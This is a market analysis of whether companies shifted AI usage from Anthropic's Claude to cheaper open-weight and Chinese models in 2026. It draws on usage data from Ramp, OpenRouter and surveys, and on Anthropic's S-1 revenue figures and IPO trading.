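| Company | Where some or most of the work went | Reasons or benefits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy | DeepSeek | Price |
| Detail | GLM and custom models | Price |
| Firetiger | DeepSeek | Price |
| Telnyx | Z.ai models | Price |
| AT&T | Open models | Price |
| Uber | Open-weight and other cheaper models | Price |
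| Tinder | Open-weight models | Price |
| Coinbase | GLM and Kimi | Price |
| Cursor | Composer, built on Kimi | Price |
| DoorDash | Kimi | Price, quality |
| Pinterest | Post-trained open models | Price, quality |
| Airbnb | Qwen, among others | Price, quality, speed |
| Harvey | Tenet and trained GLM models | Price, quality, control, competition from suppliers |
| Digital Realty | Privately hosted open-weight models | Control of data, security |

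Thirteen of the 14 mentioned price, and nine of those mentioned nothing else. Four mentioned quality, two mentioned control, and only Harvey mentioned competition from its suppliers, including both OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the 14 blamed Fable 5's hidden limits or its 30-day storage rule, though Digital Realty's reasons are close to the complaints about storage.

The count probably overrepresents companies that saved a lot of money, since they are more likely to publicise a switch. Several of the 14 also didn't say which models they had replaced, and Airbnb was already using Qwen in 2025, so the list is better evidence of the appeal of open-weight models than of why customers left Claude.

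The companies' actions also suggest that distrust was usually secondary. Telnyx still uses Fable to plan its work, Harvey still uses Claude, and Lindy still offers Sonnet. A company that seriously distrusted Anthropic would be unlikely to rely on it for the most important part of the job. Developers did tell The Information that they had been "burned" when Fable 5 disappeared soon after they built on it, and that this made them increasingly interested in open models. But they had lost confidence in access to the model because of a government order.

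SmartBear had not moved any work when Kulp interviewed Nowlan. Nowlan was one of the few named executives to mention fear of a lab's competing products. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, was also still exploring. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, thought most software vendors were considering open-weight models as protection against price changes by the big labs.

### Obstacles to using Chinese models

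A company that finds a good Chinese model may still have trouble persuading its customers to accept it. Igor Marchal of the research firm Gartner warned that publicly naming a Chinese model invites suspicion at best, and at worst damages a company's reputation and leads buyers' purchasing departments to object, according to The Next Web. Harman Kaur, technology chief at the cybersecurity company Tanium, told Kulp that the Chinese models tended to perform better but that she didn't know whether Tanium should offer them to customers. Many companies don't disclose that they use Chinese models, so public cases like those in the table probably understate how common their use is.

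Congress gave companies another reason for caution. On April 29 two House committees opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) told Airbnb that it was examining the national-security risks of building Chinese models into products that Americans use. In the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the chairmen said that Chinese companies could give American data to their government, that the models contained censorship and hidden vulnerabilities, and that some developers had illicitly distilled American models.

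Hosting the model in the United States addresses only the first accusation. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said Chinese companies had no access to its data, according to the Lowy Institute, which notes that Qwen is one of 13 models in Airbnb's customer-service agent. Censorship matters more in some products than in others. Nowlan doubted that political bias would affect SmartBear's technical tasks, such as choosing which tool to run, but it could affect a chatbot that answers questions about Taiwan.

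Hidden vulnerabilities are harder to rule out than malware. A company can avoid malware by downloading weights from the developer's official page and checking that nobody has altered the file. It can't inspect 2.8 trillion parameters for a harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and Kulp points out that developers of open-weight models usually don't reveal their training data. The company can limit the damage by restricting which files and tools the model can reach, and it can test the model's code for security flaws. Users of closed models face the same uncertainty, but few American purchasing departments distrust Anthropic as much as they distrust Moonshot.

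Large companies often buy models through Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure Foundry or Google's Vertex AI, because they have already approved those suppliers. On July 27 none of the three supported the Chinese open-weight models then attracting customers, according to The Next Web. K3's absence was to be expected, because Moonshot was due to release its weights only that day. But GLM-5.2 had been available since at least June 23, and a company that wanted it had to approve another provider or host the model itself. These catalogues change often, so the three platforms may since have added some of these models.

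European customers have an extra concern about documentation. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission suggests a threshold of about a third of the compute used to train the original model, and Harvey's training almost certainly used far less. As The Next Web points out, a European law firm using Tenet would therefore have to rely on documentation that originates with Moonshot in Beijing.

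Even without these concerns, switching takes staff time. Kaur listed decisions about which model to use, how to host it and which tasks to start with. Testing continues after the switch because models, providers and customers' requests keep changing. Firetiger's saving of about $375,000 a year could pay for much of this work. A company with a $30,000 Claude bill that cut it by the same percentage would save only about $18,600, which a few weeks of an engineer's time could use up.

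## How much usage moved

In July 2026, Chinese models accounted for more than half of the tokens that American firms bought through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Yet in Ramp's data, only about one in 16 businesses that paid for AI used such a platform. Both figures can be accurate because the first measures tokens rather than companies, and only in a marketplace where buyers compare prices. Neither shows that companies used Claude less than before. Spending on Claude slowed, but much of the slowdown was due to cheaper tokens.

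### What each measure counts

OpenRouter gives customers one API for many companies' models. Vercel, which provides tools for building websites and apps, runs a similar gateway for developers. The Next Web reported the July figure for OpenRouter and the results of a survey by the research firm IDC. The Vercel figures come from 智东西 and 机器之心.

| Source of data | Who is in the sample | Date | Result |
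|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, tokens | US firms on the marketplace | One week in July | 57% went to Chinese models |
| Vercel, share of AI use | Users of its gateway | April to May | DeepSeek rose from under 1% to 17% |
| Vercel, tokens | Users of its gateway | December to August | Open-weight models rose from 7% to 56% |
| IDC, survey answers | 260 decision-makers at US firms with over 1,000 staff | Reported in July | 47% used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, and one in five used them extensively |
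| Ramp, payments | US businesses that pay for AI through Ramp | August | 6.4% paid a model-serving platform |

Estimates of Chinese models' share of American firms' token usage on OpenRouter vary. Fortune (2026) called 58% in mid-July a record, but eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63% for the first week of the month. The analysts may have counted different customers as American firms. Across all OpenRouter customers, American models' share of tokens fell from roughly 70% to 30% in a year, according to Fortune.

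### Why the measures disagree

People who use a routing platform have usually already decided to compare models. A company that runs everything on Claude under a large contract has little reason to use OpenRouter, so its tokens are unlikely to appear there. OpenRouter is also small enough for a few big customers to shift its figures. It handled more than 20 trillion tokens a week in the summer, while Harvey alone was processing about 3 trillion a week by August. DeepSeek's jump on Vercel could likewise reflect a handful of busy apps.

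The IDC survey has a different weakness, because it counts any use. If one team at a bank tries Qwen on a single task, the bank can answer yes. About 122 of the 260 respondents answered yes. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what respondents meant by "use".

Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, was more cautious in August. He told Kulp that open-weight models were among the top three topics with his clients, but "I don't see it at scale at this point". His account is compatible with nearly half of large firms having tried a Chinese model, but harder to reconcile with one in five using them extensively, unless some respondents counted large pilots as extensive use. Likens sees only PwC's clients, but he presumably hears what they run as well as what they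 have tested.

Surveys also give higher figures than payment records for AI use in general. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026), who runs the investment firm Air Street Capital, compared a McKinsey survey with Ramp's payment records. Nearly nine in ten McKinsey respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, while Ramp's figure for September was 55.9% of businesses. McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries, and many worked at very large companies. Benaich notes that Ramp counts a US business only if it paid for an AI product that month.

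Ramp's records can miss purchases through cloud providers and large contracts that a company pays outside Ramp. They also miss companies that download a model for free and run it on their own servers, so some of the most likely users of open weights don't show up. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that heavily regulated businesses, which want to keep data on their own systems, were among the most interested.

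The 6.4% figure could also be too high, because Ramp can't see which model a customer uses on a model-serving platform, and these platforms sell closed models too. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian concluded that the true share using open models was probably lower. Since he can't measure self-hosting either, I think the figure is a better guide to the trend than to the level, which it shows only roughly. The share was 4.5% in January, so it grew by about two fifths in seven months.

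### From tokens to spending

A large share of tokens can be a small share of spending. Suppose American firms bought 100 million tokens on OpenRouter, 57 million of them from Chinese models. At 87 cents per million, V4-Pro's output price in July, the Chinese tokens would cost about $50. The other 43 million would cost $860 at $20 per million, which is an assumed price and not a measured average. The Chinese models would then account for about 5% of spending.

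The result depends heavily on the two prices:

| Price per million Chinese tokens | Assumed price per million other tokens | Chinese share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $0.87 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | $20 | 5% |
| $0.87 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | $5 | 19% |
| $4.40 (GLM-5.2) | $20 | 23% |
| $15 (Kimi K3) | $20 | 50% |

The true share in July was probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Fortune reported that Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 and DeepSeek's models had the most traffic on OpenRouter that month, followed by Kimi.

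However, the closed labs can lose much more in sales than the 5% of spending that goes to Chinese models. If customers had bought all 100 million tokens at $20 per million, they would have paid $2,000 instead of about $910. By that measure, the closed labs lost $1,140 in sales, while the sellers of the Chinese models gained only $50. This is the most the labs could have lost, because customers use more tokens when prices are low and would not have bought all of them at $20.

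Ramp's customers show a milder version of the same effect. Ramp reports that frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol made up 45% of its customers' tokens around the start of September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that these models made up 67.7% of the customers' spending that month. If the two figures cover comparable purchases, a frontier token cost on average about two and a half times as much as a non-frontier token. This gap is much smaller than the one between Fable and DeepSeek because many of the cheaper tokens came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

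### Whether companies used Claude less

OpenRouter's headline figures group Anthropic with other American companies, but Ramp tracks it separately. Ramp changed its method in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), so the 34.4% it first reported for Anthropic for April is not comparable with later months. The table shows the share of businesses that paid each company under the new method. The April and September figures are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp reported.

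| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

On these figures, Anthropic probably took the lead in May, a month later than Ramp had announced. It gained about six percentage points between April and October, while OpenAI gained one. If distrust of Anthropic in particular had driven many customers away, Anthropic should have done worse than OpenAI. That happened only in September, and the change was small enough to disappear in a later revision.

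Businesses that tried other models mostly kept paying Anthropic. In June, 93.2% of those using model-serving platforms also paid Anthropic, and 85.8% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Their median AI spending that month was $248 per employee, 21% more than in May and about 23 times that of the typical business that buys AI. They seem to have added cheap models to a growing AI budget. Okta, which manages employees' logins, found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June.

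These counts include companies that moved most of their work elsewhere but kept paying Anthropic. This is a serious limitation because 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Kharazian. A few dozen heavy users could cut their spending sharply without changing the table.

Spending figures show a slowdown. The top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,205 per employee on AI in August, 9.7% less than in July. Ramp warned that this group is small, that its figures often change later, and that many engineers take August off. Total AI spending reached a new peak in October, but spending on Anthropic tokens rose only 0.5% that month, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI.

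Falling prices explain much of this. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September, and by another 21% in the month to Kharazian's November letter. If Claude's prices fell by the same 21%, customers who spent 0.5% more in October bought about 27% more Claude tokens. In an index that covers only Anthropic, the price customers actually paid per million tokens fell from over $1.70 in mid-September to 83 cents, according to 许 in *AI交易裂缝扩大*. Part of that fall may come from customers choosing cheaper Claude models.

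Claude's use therefore probably grew, but more slowly than AI use as a whole. 许 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that total demand for tokens had risen about 18-fold since December, while demand for frontier models grew half as fast. Use of American models on OpenRouter could also have grown more slowly than the total. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's token volume had nearly tripled since March. Even if volume had only tripled over the whole year in which American models' share fell from 70% to 30%, those models would have handled 29% more tokens at the end than at the start.

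Many customers saved money without leaving Anthropic or OpenAI. Ramp found that cheaper closed models, such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra, drove the growth in token use, and that some companies had made them the default for all staff. Kharazian concluded that open-weight and Chinese models were not driving the trend.

Open-weight models may have affected those bills indirectly. According to 许, OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by up to 80% in late July, within three days of Moonshot publishing K3's weights. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". If so, competition from Kimi can reduce Anthropic's revenue even from customers who have never used Kimi.

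### What the timing shows

Three events could have pushed customers away from Claude: the launch of Claude Design on April 17, the launch of Fable 5 on June 9 and the release of Kimi K3 on July 16. The dates can at least rule out each event as the cause of any earlier change in usage.

Much of the rise on OpenRouter came before all three. Chinese models had accounted for at least 30% of US firms' tokens every week since February 8, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures cited by Park. Asplund puts more of the rise after March and describes the Chinese share of the whole platform until then as a small fraction. If he is right, Claude Design could have played a larger part, though a rise that started in March would still have begun before it.

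The timing of DeepSeek's jump on Vercel fits Claude Design better, because the jump came in the following month. But Lindy and others were testing DeepSeek V4 in the same weeks to save money, and a new cheap model would produce the same jump whether or not anyone was worried about Figma.

Complaints about Claude's cost also came before Fable 5. On June 2, Axios quoted an early Anthropic investor who said companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude. Matt Rogers, who runs the startup Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Fable's hidden limits and storage rule may have added to this existing pressure.

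They also applied to a model that few businesses used much. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month back on sale, and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Kharazian attributed Fable's low share to its price. Some businesses may also have avoided it because of the storage rule, but the figures don't distinguish between the two reasons.

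K3 came too late to explain why Chinese models already had more than half of US firms' tokens in early July. The Kimi app had about 86,000 US downloads in the week after K3's release, almost five times as many as the week before, according to Fortune (2026). But app downloads don't measure company adoption, since a company would use K3 through an API or run the weights. Among Ramp's AI-buying businesses, the share paying model-serving platforms grew by about a quarter of a percentage point a month from January to June and at about the same rate in July and August, so neither Fable 5 nor K3 visibly sped up that growth.

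Distrust may have had an effect even though the trend was steady. Companies take weeks or months to test a new model, so a founder alarmed by Claude Design in April might not have moved work until July, when K3 and the Journal's stories were in the news. Prices, model quality and access to Fable were also changing in those months, and any of them could have produced the same trend.

A better test would compare application companies in markets that Anthropic has entered, such as design and legal software, with similar companies in markets it has not. Both groups face the same token prices, so if the first group cut its use of Claude by much more, fear of competition would be the more likely reason. This test would need spending figures by customer and by model. Ramp began tracking AI spending by department in November, and its data shows that engineering teams account for 72% of the total.

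## Anthropic's revenue and customers after the shift

Anthropic has the figures for each customer's spending that such a test would need, but it has published only totals. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, when the Journal reported the backlash. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Anthropic may therefore have lost a lot of sales from customers who left or cut back, even though its total revenue rose.

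### Revenue by quarter

The October 26 filing covered results only up to June 30. Anthropic added the third quarter a week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the two most recent quarters, and Fortune (2026) gives the figures for the first quarter and for the second quarter of 2025. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is Sacra's full-year total minus its total for the first nine months.

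| Quarter | Revenue | Added since the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | $0.60 billion | 76% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04 billion | $0.66 billion | 48% |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $2.69 billion | 132% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.82 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion | 47% |

Growth in the third quarter was about the same as at the end of 2025, before Claude Design, Fable 5 or Kimi K3 existed. Growth was faster in the first half of 2026, when companies were encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible. By July, many of those companies were looking for savings. A temporary rise in spending would produce this pattern even if nobody had lost trust in Anthropic.

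Anthropic's losses are a poor guide to what its customers did. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Before that adjustment, Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

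### Why growth slowed

Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and growth about 52%, assuming customers had bought just as much at the higher prices. Anthropic would have needed $28.2 billion to grow by 144% again, so lower prices account for about a twentieth of the shortfall.

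The full effect of price competition was probably larger than the $600 million. That figure apparently doesn't include customers who switched from an expensive Claude model to a cheaper one. It also can't include work that went to DeepSeek or Kimi, since Anthropic has no record of what it would have earned from that work.

Anthropic's size contributed more to the slowdown. Even if it had added $6.8 billion in the third quarter, as it did in the second, growth would have dropped to 59%. It actually added $5.4 billion, or $1.4 billion less. The price cuts look more important when compared with that shortfall, because their $600 million is about two fifths of it. But a larger base doesn't necessarily slow growth. Anthropic's growth rate rose between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, even as its quarterly revenue grew almost sixfold.

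The suspension of Fable 5 is an unlikely cause, because it ran from June 12 to July 1, almost entirely in the second quarter. Any sales lost in June lowered second-quarter revenue and so slightly raised the third quarter's growth rate. The suspension could still have hurt later sales if customers who lost access to Fable built their products on other models. In its first month back, Fable accounted for 11.4% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models. If that share was typical and the suspension had halved demand for Fable, Anthropic would have lost about $1.9 billion in the third quarter. Without that loss, its revenue would have grown by about 63%.

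A shortage of computing capacity may also have held sales back. Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter, and its ratios imply about $5.6 billion in the second. Spending therefore rose by roughly 78%, far more than revenue. Anthropic told investors that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. It would have little reason to rent expensive machines at short notice if it expected demand to fall. However, Anthropic also uses its machines to train models, and the totals don't show how much of the extra capacity served customers.

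In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) proposed several other causes. He thought Anthropic's models had compared poorly with its rivals' for a while, because people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned Fable's data-retention rule and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Of these, only the retention rule clearly involves trust, and it applied to a model that most businesses used little. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

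Sacra's estimates suggest that it may have done so. They put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. Since third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, August and September must have averaged roughly $70 billion annualised. Growth would then have been slow in late summer and much faster in October. A slowdown caused by a summer lull or a shortage of machines could end that quickly, while lost trust would probably take longer to repair. But these are estimates, and Anthropic left its own October figure blank in the amendment. Ramp's data doesn't show the same recovery, with its customers' spending on Anthropic tokens up only 0.5% in October.

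### Who pays Anthropic

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the 12 months to September 30. According to Rijo, more than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million. The 11,900 contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue in that period, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from roughly 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro.

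The count of large customers can include some that have already left. A startup that spent $150,000 on Claude between January and June, then moved everything to GLM in July, would still have been counted in September. It would drop out of the count only as its earlier spending fell outside the 12-month window.

Metered use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. That leaves Anthropic exposed if customers cut back. Axios warned in June that the company's reliance on businesses could become its "Achilles heel".

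Customers had committed to little of their future spending. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded as sales, less than it earned in the third quarter. The amount had risen from $10.8 billion in June, so customers as a group committed to more spending during the backlash, though a few large contracts could account for the whole increase.

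Anthropic cannot reduce its own commitments nearly as easily. It owes $69.8 billion under computing contracts and leases in the 12 months from the end of September, about five times its contracted revenue. A year of sales at the third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it was in no immediate danger. But it has planned for demand to keep growing, and that plan becomes riskier when customers move their routine work elsewhere, even if they don't leave completely.

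### The five largest customers

Sacra reports that the five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue over the first nine months and that everyone else brought in 79% in the third quarter, which leaves 21% for the top five. Their share of the first half follows from these figures:

| Period | Total revenue | Share from the top five | Revenue from the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months | $33.2 billion | 25% | $8.3 billion |
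| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 21% | $3.6 billion |
| First half (the difference) | $16.3 billion | about 29% | $4.7 billion |

Because the two reported percentages are rounded, the first-half share could be anywhere from about 28% to 31%. The five largest customers in the third quarter may also differ from the five largest over the nine months. If they do, the nine-month group must have contributed less than 21% in the third quarter, and its first-half share would be higher than 29%.

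Anthropic's largest customers very probably increased their spending much more slowly than the rest in the third quarter. If the same five customers provided 29% of revenue in the second quarter, they spent about $3.4 billion, and their spending grew by about 6% in the third, while everyone else's grew by about 64%. Because of rounding, the 6% rise could be anything from a 2% fall to a 14% rise. The estimate would also change if the five customers' share differed between the first and second quarters.

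Very large buyers have the most to gain from routing and from training their own models, so a move to cheaper models should appear among them first. They are also the most likely to get discounts, which would slow their spending even if they used Claude just as much. Neither explanation requires them to distrust Anthropic. Sacra doesn't name the five, so it is unclear whether any of them compete with Anthropic.

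According to Patience, the Journal reported that two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half, or about $3.3 billion. Two customers had provided about 30% in 2025, so Anthropic had become less dependent on its biggest buyers. Patience was wary of treating the slower growth as a crisis, but he wanted Anthropic's reliance on two customers explained before valuing the company at $1.5 trillion.

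### What a retention rate of 900% can hide

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of approximately 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much in total. This sounds like proof that they were staying. But a few fast-growing customers can make up for many departures, as this invented group of ten shows:

| Customers a year ago | Paid then | Pay now |
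|---|---|---|
| Four that have left | $4 million | $0 |
| Five that have grown | $5 million | $20 million |
| One that has grown very fast | $1 million | $70 million |
| Total | $10 million | $90 million |

Revenue retention is 900%, even though 40% of the customers have left. The figure also doesn't show whether the customers who stayed moved most of their work elsewhere. For example, one of the five customers in the middle row might have needed $16 million worth of Claude usage this year, but sent three quarters of the work to an open-weight model and paid Anthropic $4 million. It would still be counted as a customer whose spending had quadrupled from $1 million.

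Retention also responds slowly because it compares customers' spending with a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than eight times that of the third quarter of 2025. If every customer had stopped increasing its spending on July 1, retention could still have been several hundred percent in September. A shift that began in the summer of 2026 will become much easier to see in the second half of 2027, when Anthropic compares its customers' spending with their spending after the boom.

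The published totals don't show how many customers left, how much revenue came from application companies, or how much those companies spent in markets that Anthropic had entered. Total revenue, the number of large customers and net retention might have looked much the same even if sales to legal and design startups had fallen by half while sales to banks and retailers rose sharply.

### What Anthropic told investors about competition

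Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that it did not expect revenue to keep growing as fast as it had in early 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It added that revenue might not grow at all. Companies selling shares routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't mean that Anthropic expected customers to leave.

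Anthropic also discussed Fable's data retention rule on page 49 of the filing, according to Mowshowitz. The rule was important enough to disclose, but the disclosure doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic lost, because a prospectus lists many possible problems, including ones that have cost the company little.

Application companies had more reason to worry about Anthropic's plans. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes an ambition to go beyond answering questions and writing code to millions of autonomous collaborators, which would handle assignments lasting weeks. An agent that can complete a long legal or financial assignment does much of what an application company sells. Anthropic could therefore end up competing with many more of its customers, even without singling any of them out.

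Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. If he is right, Anthropic is relying mainly on staying ahead of other developers. That would also protect it from open-weight models, because customers would keep paying more for Claude as long as it could do valuable work that cheaper models could not. The plan does less to protect sales for routine work, where a model only has to be good enough.

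### Startups with their own models

Anthropic addressed this risk more directly in a slide about startups building their own models, which it showed at an investor forum in its offices. It pointed out that Harvey still needed Opus for its hardest tasks. That is only partly reassuring, because in Cursor's SQLite test, keeping Opus only as the planner would still have cut Anthropic's revenue from the job by more than four fifths.

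Harvey was one of several examples. Constantin reports that Abridge was building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights and that Ramp was considering training a model for the first time. Ramp's co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said the idea "made absolutely no sense a year ago" but was starting to make much more sense. These plans give Ramp some commercial interest in the market it tracks, though its published data has generally been favourable to Anthropic.

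The investment firms Sequoia Capital and General Catalyst were funding this move towards startups' own models. Both had also invested in Anthropic in 2026, and Sequoia co-led the company's $65 billion round in May. They evidently saw the two investments as compatible. An investor can expect Anthropic to keep growing and also think a startup should avoid paying it for every request.

A PitchBook analyst note written before the filing, *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, argued that large customers would be hard to dislodge because Claude Code was part of the systems they used to test and release software and to comply with regulations. It said open-weight models were narrowing the gap in test scores but could not replace those integrations or the support that came with them. It expected a lead in test scores to fade within a year or so, but thought switching would still be difficult.

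This argument is more convincing for a bank than for a startup. A bank may have to repeat security reviews and retrain thousands of employees before it can replace Claude Code. The startup Lindy replaced the model behind an API, and its own engineers controlled the rest of the product. Such different switching costs would explain how Anthropic could grow quickly while application companies moved their work. PitchBook also saw a danger in Anthropic's reliance on coding, since its revenue would shrink if companies spread that work over several specialised tools.

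In 2026 Anthropic committed an initial $100 million to deepening those connections through its Claude Partner Network, which offers partners training, technical support and help with developing the market. According to Sacra, the consulting firm Deloitte had made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC was using Claude internally and building it into work for clients. Anthropic also had a $200 million partnership with the data company Snowflake that included joint sales to large businesses.

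These arrangements can bring in customers who want someone else to install and maintain their AI systems. They do little for a company in Figma's position, which would need advance notice of competing products or a promise that Anthropic would stay out of its market. The $100 million is also only about 0.6% of one quarter's revenue for Anthropic.

### The November listing

Investors knew Anthropic's growth had slowed when they bought the shares. They still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That price valued the company at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Buyers must have expected years of further growth, so they evidently did not think cheaper models would soon take most of Anthropic's business.

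Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. They opened at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters that day, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted a ban on using AI to autonomously build more powerful AI. They thought Anthropic was developing its technology too fast, whereas the July protesters had accused it of keeping that technology to itself. Releasing the weights would have satisfied many of the July protesters but probably alarmed this group.

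The gains disappeared within days. On November 24 the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). The cause was not immediately clear (Inquisitr, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). The technology analyst Dan Ives said investors were putting money into other companies' shares. The price recovered to $91.88 on December 4, rising 11% in one day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

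Swings this large within three weeks can't reflect equally large changes in the number of businesses using Claude. Fourth-quarter results will be more informative. If revenue grows faster than 47% despite the autumn price cuts, the summer slowdown was probably temporary. If growth slows again even though Anthropic has more computing capacity, it will become more likely that customers are leaving or spending less.
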